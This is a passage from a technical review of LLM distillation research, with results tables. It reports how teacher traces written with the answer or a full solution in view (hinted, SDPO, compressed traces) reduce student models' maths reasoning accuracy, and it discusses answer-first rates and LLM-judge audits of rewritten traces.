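| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 | – |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 | 17.4 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 | – |

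The rise in answer-first rate and the loss of accuracy have a correlation of 0.96, with roughly one point of accuracy lost for each extra point of answer-first rate. Only four of the eight losses were predicted in advance, though. Lee and colleagues fitted a line to four models, used it to predict the losses of two more, and refitted it as results came in before predicting the last two. All four predictions were too low, by 0.2 to 5.4 points, but they put the models in the right order.

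With eight models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. A ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, had the largest rise, at 45.5 points, but both of its students fell below 5% accuracy and wrote endless loops, so there was no meaningful loss to compare with the prediction. Phi-4-reasoning also looped in the tests of confidence filtering, so blind training may have made an existing weakness worse. The rule remains untested for models with a very large rise.

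The three R1-Distill students lost the least, but their results need careful interpretation. Even blind traces lowered the Llama student's accuracy, from 77.8% to 65.8%, so its small loss is the difference between two students that training had made less accurate. The 7B student started at 79.6% and seems to have gained ten points from blind traces and a few from hinted ones. But DeepSeek reported 92.8% for that model on the same test, so the training may only have restored accuracy that the model lost because of Lee and colleagues' test setup.

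In ordinary distillation, the teacher and student are different models. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points when Llama-Nemotron-8B wrote the traces and 10.2 when GLM-Z1-9B did. When Qwen3-8B wrote the traces for Qwen3-1.7B, the average loss was 6.9 points, but the losses in the three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0, so the average is very uncertain. Hinted traces also hurt performance in programming, where a reference solution served as the known answer and every training trace ended in code that passed its tests. The student's pass rate on one benchmark fell from 68.3% to 58.8%.

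Developers usually give hints only for the problems a model has failed, and this practice did less damage. When Lee and colleagues added hinted traces for failed problems to a set of blind ones, making 45.8% of the total hinted, the student's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 91.2%. If damage were proportional to the share of hinted traces, accuracy would have fallen by about 7 points rather than 4. The loss may have been smaller because the extra problems also taught the student something.

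### Early and late answers in the same set

If stating the answer early is a sign of a harmful trace, a student trained only on traces that do this should do worst. Lee and colleagues split the 935 hinted traces into 438 that gave the answer in the first fifth and 497 that didn't, and trained a student on each group. Some problems may naturally produce early answers, so they also trained students on the blind traces for the same two groups of problems.

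| Problems | Accuracy, blind traces | Accuracy, hinted traces | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hinted trace gives the answer early | 94.0% | 64.2% | 29.8 points |
| Hinted trace gives it late or never | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6 points |

The extra loss from early answers, after allowing for the choice of problems, is

$$(86.2-64.2)-(94.8-94.0)=21.2\text{ points}.$$

The four scores come from one training run, in which the two hinted students were 22.0 points apart. Beside these scores, Lee and colleagues report a gap of 16.9 points, which is the average over three runs. The gaps in the other two runs were 13.2 and 18.0 points, so the table shows the run with the largest effect. The average is the better estimate, and it still supports the claim that the early-answer traces cause most of the harm.

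The control students also show that an early mention of the answer isn't harmful in itself. For the problems in the first row, 48.9% of the blind traces also mentioned the answer early, and the student trained on them scored 94.0%. A filter that removed every trace with an early mention would therefore discard some good traces.

In a further test, Lee and colleagues deleted the line that first stated the answer from each of the 438 early traces, a median cut of 1.4% of the text. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%. This is only one run, but the gain is large. Learning to state an answer at the start seems to do more damage than learning from the argument that follows, because removing one line shouldn't help so much if the whole trace were a harmful rationalisation.

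### Why multiple-choice scores didn't fall

The hinted student showed no clear loss on two multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored 40.2%, compared with 37.6% for the blind student and 41.9% for the model before training. On 2,000 MMLU questions, the hinted student scored 54.0%, the blind student 54.8% and the model before training 54.9%. Lee and colleagues explain that a model taking these tests selects an option rather than deriving an answer, so damage to its ability to derive answers matters less.

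This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The students had trained on maths traces, so the experiment doesn't test hints for multiple-choice questions. The original model's scores also look low. Qwen3-8B got 72.9% on the medical exam questions with its long-reasoning mode turned off, so its 54.9% on MMLU suggests that it reasoned very little there or that the program missed some of its answers. If the models hardly reasoned on MMLU, their scores there can't show much damage to their reasoning.

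Jiang and colleagues gave the teacher hints on multiple-choice questions and asked it to reason toward the answer, the kind of request that did the most harm in maths. Removing the hinted traces reduced the rise in step errors by about a quarter. This is consistent with the flat scores on GPQA and MMLU, because Lee and colleagues measured only answers there, and a student can keep choosing the right option while its claims about that option get worse.

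In the medical study, the teacher got hints only on questions it struggled with, so the effects of hints and difficulty are also hard to separate. A teacher that doesn't know a medical fact may well invent one to justify the answer it has to reach. In the main maths experiment, the model could solve every problem without help, so missing knowledge is a less likely cause.

The two studies seem to disagree about when the student settles on an answer. After distillation, the medical student was less committed to its eventual answer before reasoning, whereas the hinted maths student stated its answers earlier. The small share of hints in the medical data could explain this. The tests also differed, since the medical test used the model's probabilities for the four options and the maths test used a search of its text.

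### Teachers that see a full solution

A worked solution gives a teacher much more help than a bare answer. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, varied how much help the 7B R1-Distill student got on 100 maths problems that it usually failed. The study counted occurrences of ten words that often express uncertainty in a trace, including "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

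| Material shown with the problem | Correct answers | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Short solution, without the thinking behind it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including the thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter responses explain much of the fall in uncertainty words, but their rate also dropped, from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens.

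Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 correct responses written without help, and separately on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Before training | Trained on unaided responses | Trained on solution-guided responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 20.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1 | 87.7 | 57.0 |
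| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 65.5 |

On MATH-500, the student that Kim and colleagues trained on guided responses scored 25 points lower than the one trained on unaided responses. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the same model lost 7 points when the hint was only an answer. The prompts also differed. Kim and colleagues' prompt gave the solution and only asked the model to solve the original question correctly. A neutral request therefore seems to be enough to cause harm when the prompt includes a full solution, though it did little harm when the prompt included only the answer.

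The guided responses were also shorter, at about 2,000 tokens against 12,000 for the unaided ones, and Kim and colleagues didn't train on unaided responses cut to the same length. Their best evidence that uncertainty itself matters comes from RL. When they penalised the ten words during otherwise ordinary RL, the model's accuracy fell, though by less than when it learned from a teacher that had the solution. But the penalty also shortened the responses, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of uncertainty from that of length.

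An earlier paper from the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), trained models on 800 of their own traces with the uncertain wording suppressed. The 7B R1-Distill student fell from 50% to 30% on AIME 2024. That is only six of 30 questions, but three other models also got worse.

The on-policy experiments used SDPO, the self-distillation method from the work on calibration, with a teacher that could see a full solution. The 7B student's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, apparently relative to its starting score of 54.7%, while ordinary RL raised it to 56.0%. The drop was smaller when the thinking was removed from the solution shown to the teacher. SDPO also made the student's next-token predictions more certain, lowering their average entropy from 0.378 to 0.248, while ordinary RL raised it to 0.401.

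A more direct style can miss mistakes, as one AIME problem shows. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the numbers read across the rows add up to 999 and the numbers read down the columns add up to 99. The SDPO student correctly derived that the top row's digits must add up to 8 and that the two digits in each column must add up to 9. It then left out the first condition and counted $10\times10\times10=1000$ grids. It checked its work only against the sample grid in the question, which satisfied both conditions and so couldn't expose the mistake. The student trained by ordinary RL used both conditions and got the right answer, 45.

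### When extra help for the teacher is useful

In earlier work, SDPO had greatly improved accuracy on chemistry questions. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the chemistry and maths results to how varied the problems were. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test questions are of the same types. The maths training covered about 14,000 different problems, and the test problems came from other sources. A student model may lose little by leaving out expressions of uncertainty when the questions are of a familiar kind.

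One experiment tested this by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 maths problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind ordinary RL. But on unfamiliar test problems, the smallest training sets harmed performance the most. A developer who tested only on questions like those in training could easily mistake the result for a success.

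*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a wider set of tests on code, science, tool use and maths. Two self-distillation methods produced gains that didn't consistently carry over to unseen problems, and most of these gains came from overfitting or the transfer of existing reasoning habits. A review of this work, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), also lists full solutions as harmful to models that write long traces, but finds that critiques of specific errors and feedback from running code can help.

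It probably matters whether the student could have found the information given to the teacher. Showing the teacher the decisive passage helped in the science-paper experiment, where the student had the whole paper in its prompt. A student model solving maths problems has no worked solution to look at, so it can copy the teacher's directness without the solution that justified it.

### Checking rewritten traces

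Developers also rewrite traces to make training cheaper. In *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026), two large teachers each wrote about 280,000 correct traces, and two other models compressed them to 9–21% of their original length. Students trained on the compressed traces wrote much shorter answers but were less accurate than those trained on the originals in all 14 comparisons. For example, a 9B student scored 86.6% with original traces and 83.4% or 81.7% with compressed ones.

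Answer filtering can't check this kind of rewriting, because the program attaches the correct answer to the compressed trace whatever the trace contains. Griot and colleagues therefore had an LLM judge compare one teacher's compressed traces with the originals. The judge looked for unsupported claims, missing steps and contradictions, and assessed whether the compressed trace still supported the correct answer. They call a compressed trace faithful if it agrees with the original.

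The judge rated about 98% of the traces from each compressor as faithful. On GSM8K, it rated over 99% as faithful, yet only about 85% of the compressed traces supported the correct answer, even though every original trace had ended with that answer. Griot and colleagues don't explain the gap. The compressors may have left out the last line of the calculation, or the judge may have been too strict about how the result was stated. A person could probably find the cause by reading a few dozen of the failures.

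They conclude that corrupted traces are too rare to explain most of the lost accuracy. That is reasonable but not certain, since the hinted traces in the medical study were also a small share of the data and had a sizeable effect. No people labeled the traces, so the judge's error rate is unknown. The check also can't detect errors that the compressed trace repeats from the original, such as the false claim that 289 is prime.

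Even so, this audit is a useful example of how to check training data. It covered every compressed trace from one teacher, including those with correct answers, and recorded what kind of fault the judge found. It would also make sense to measure the answer-first rate, because the compressors saw the correct answer along with the trace. A compressed trace could move the answer to its opening line and still agree with the original on every point, but a simple text search would find it.
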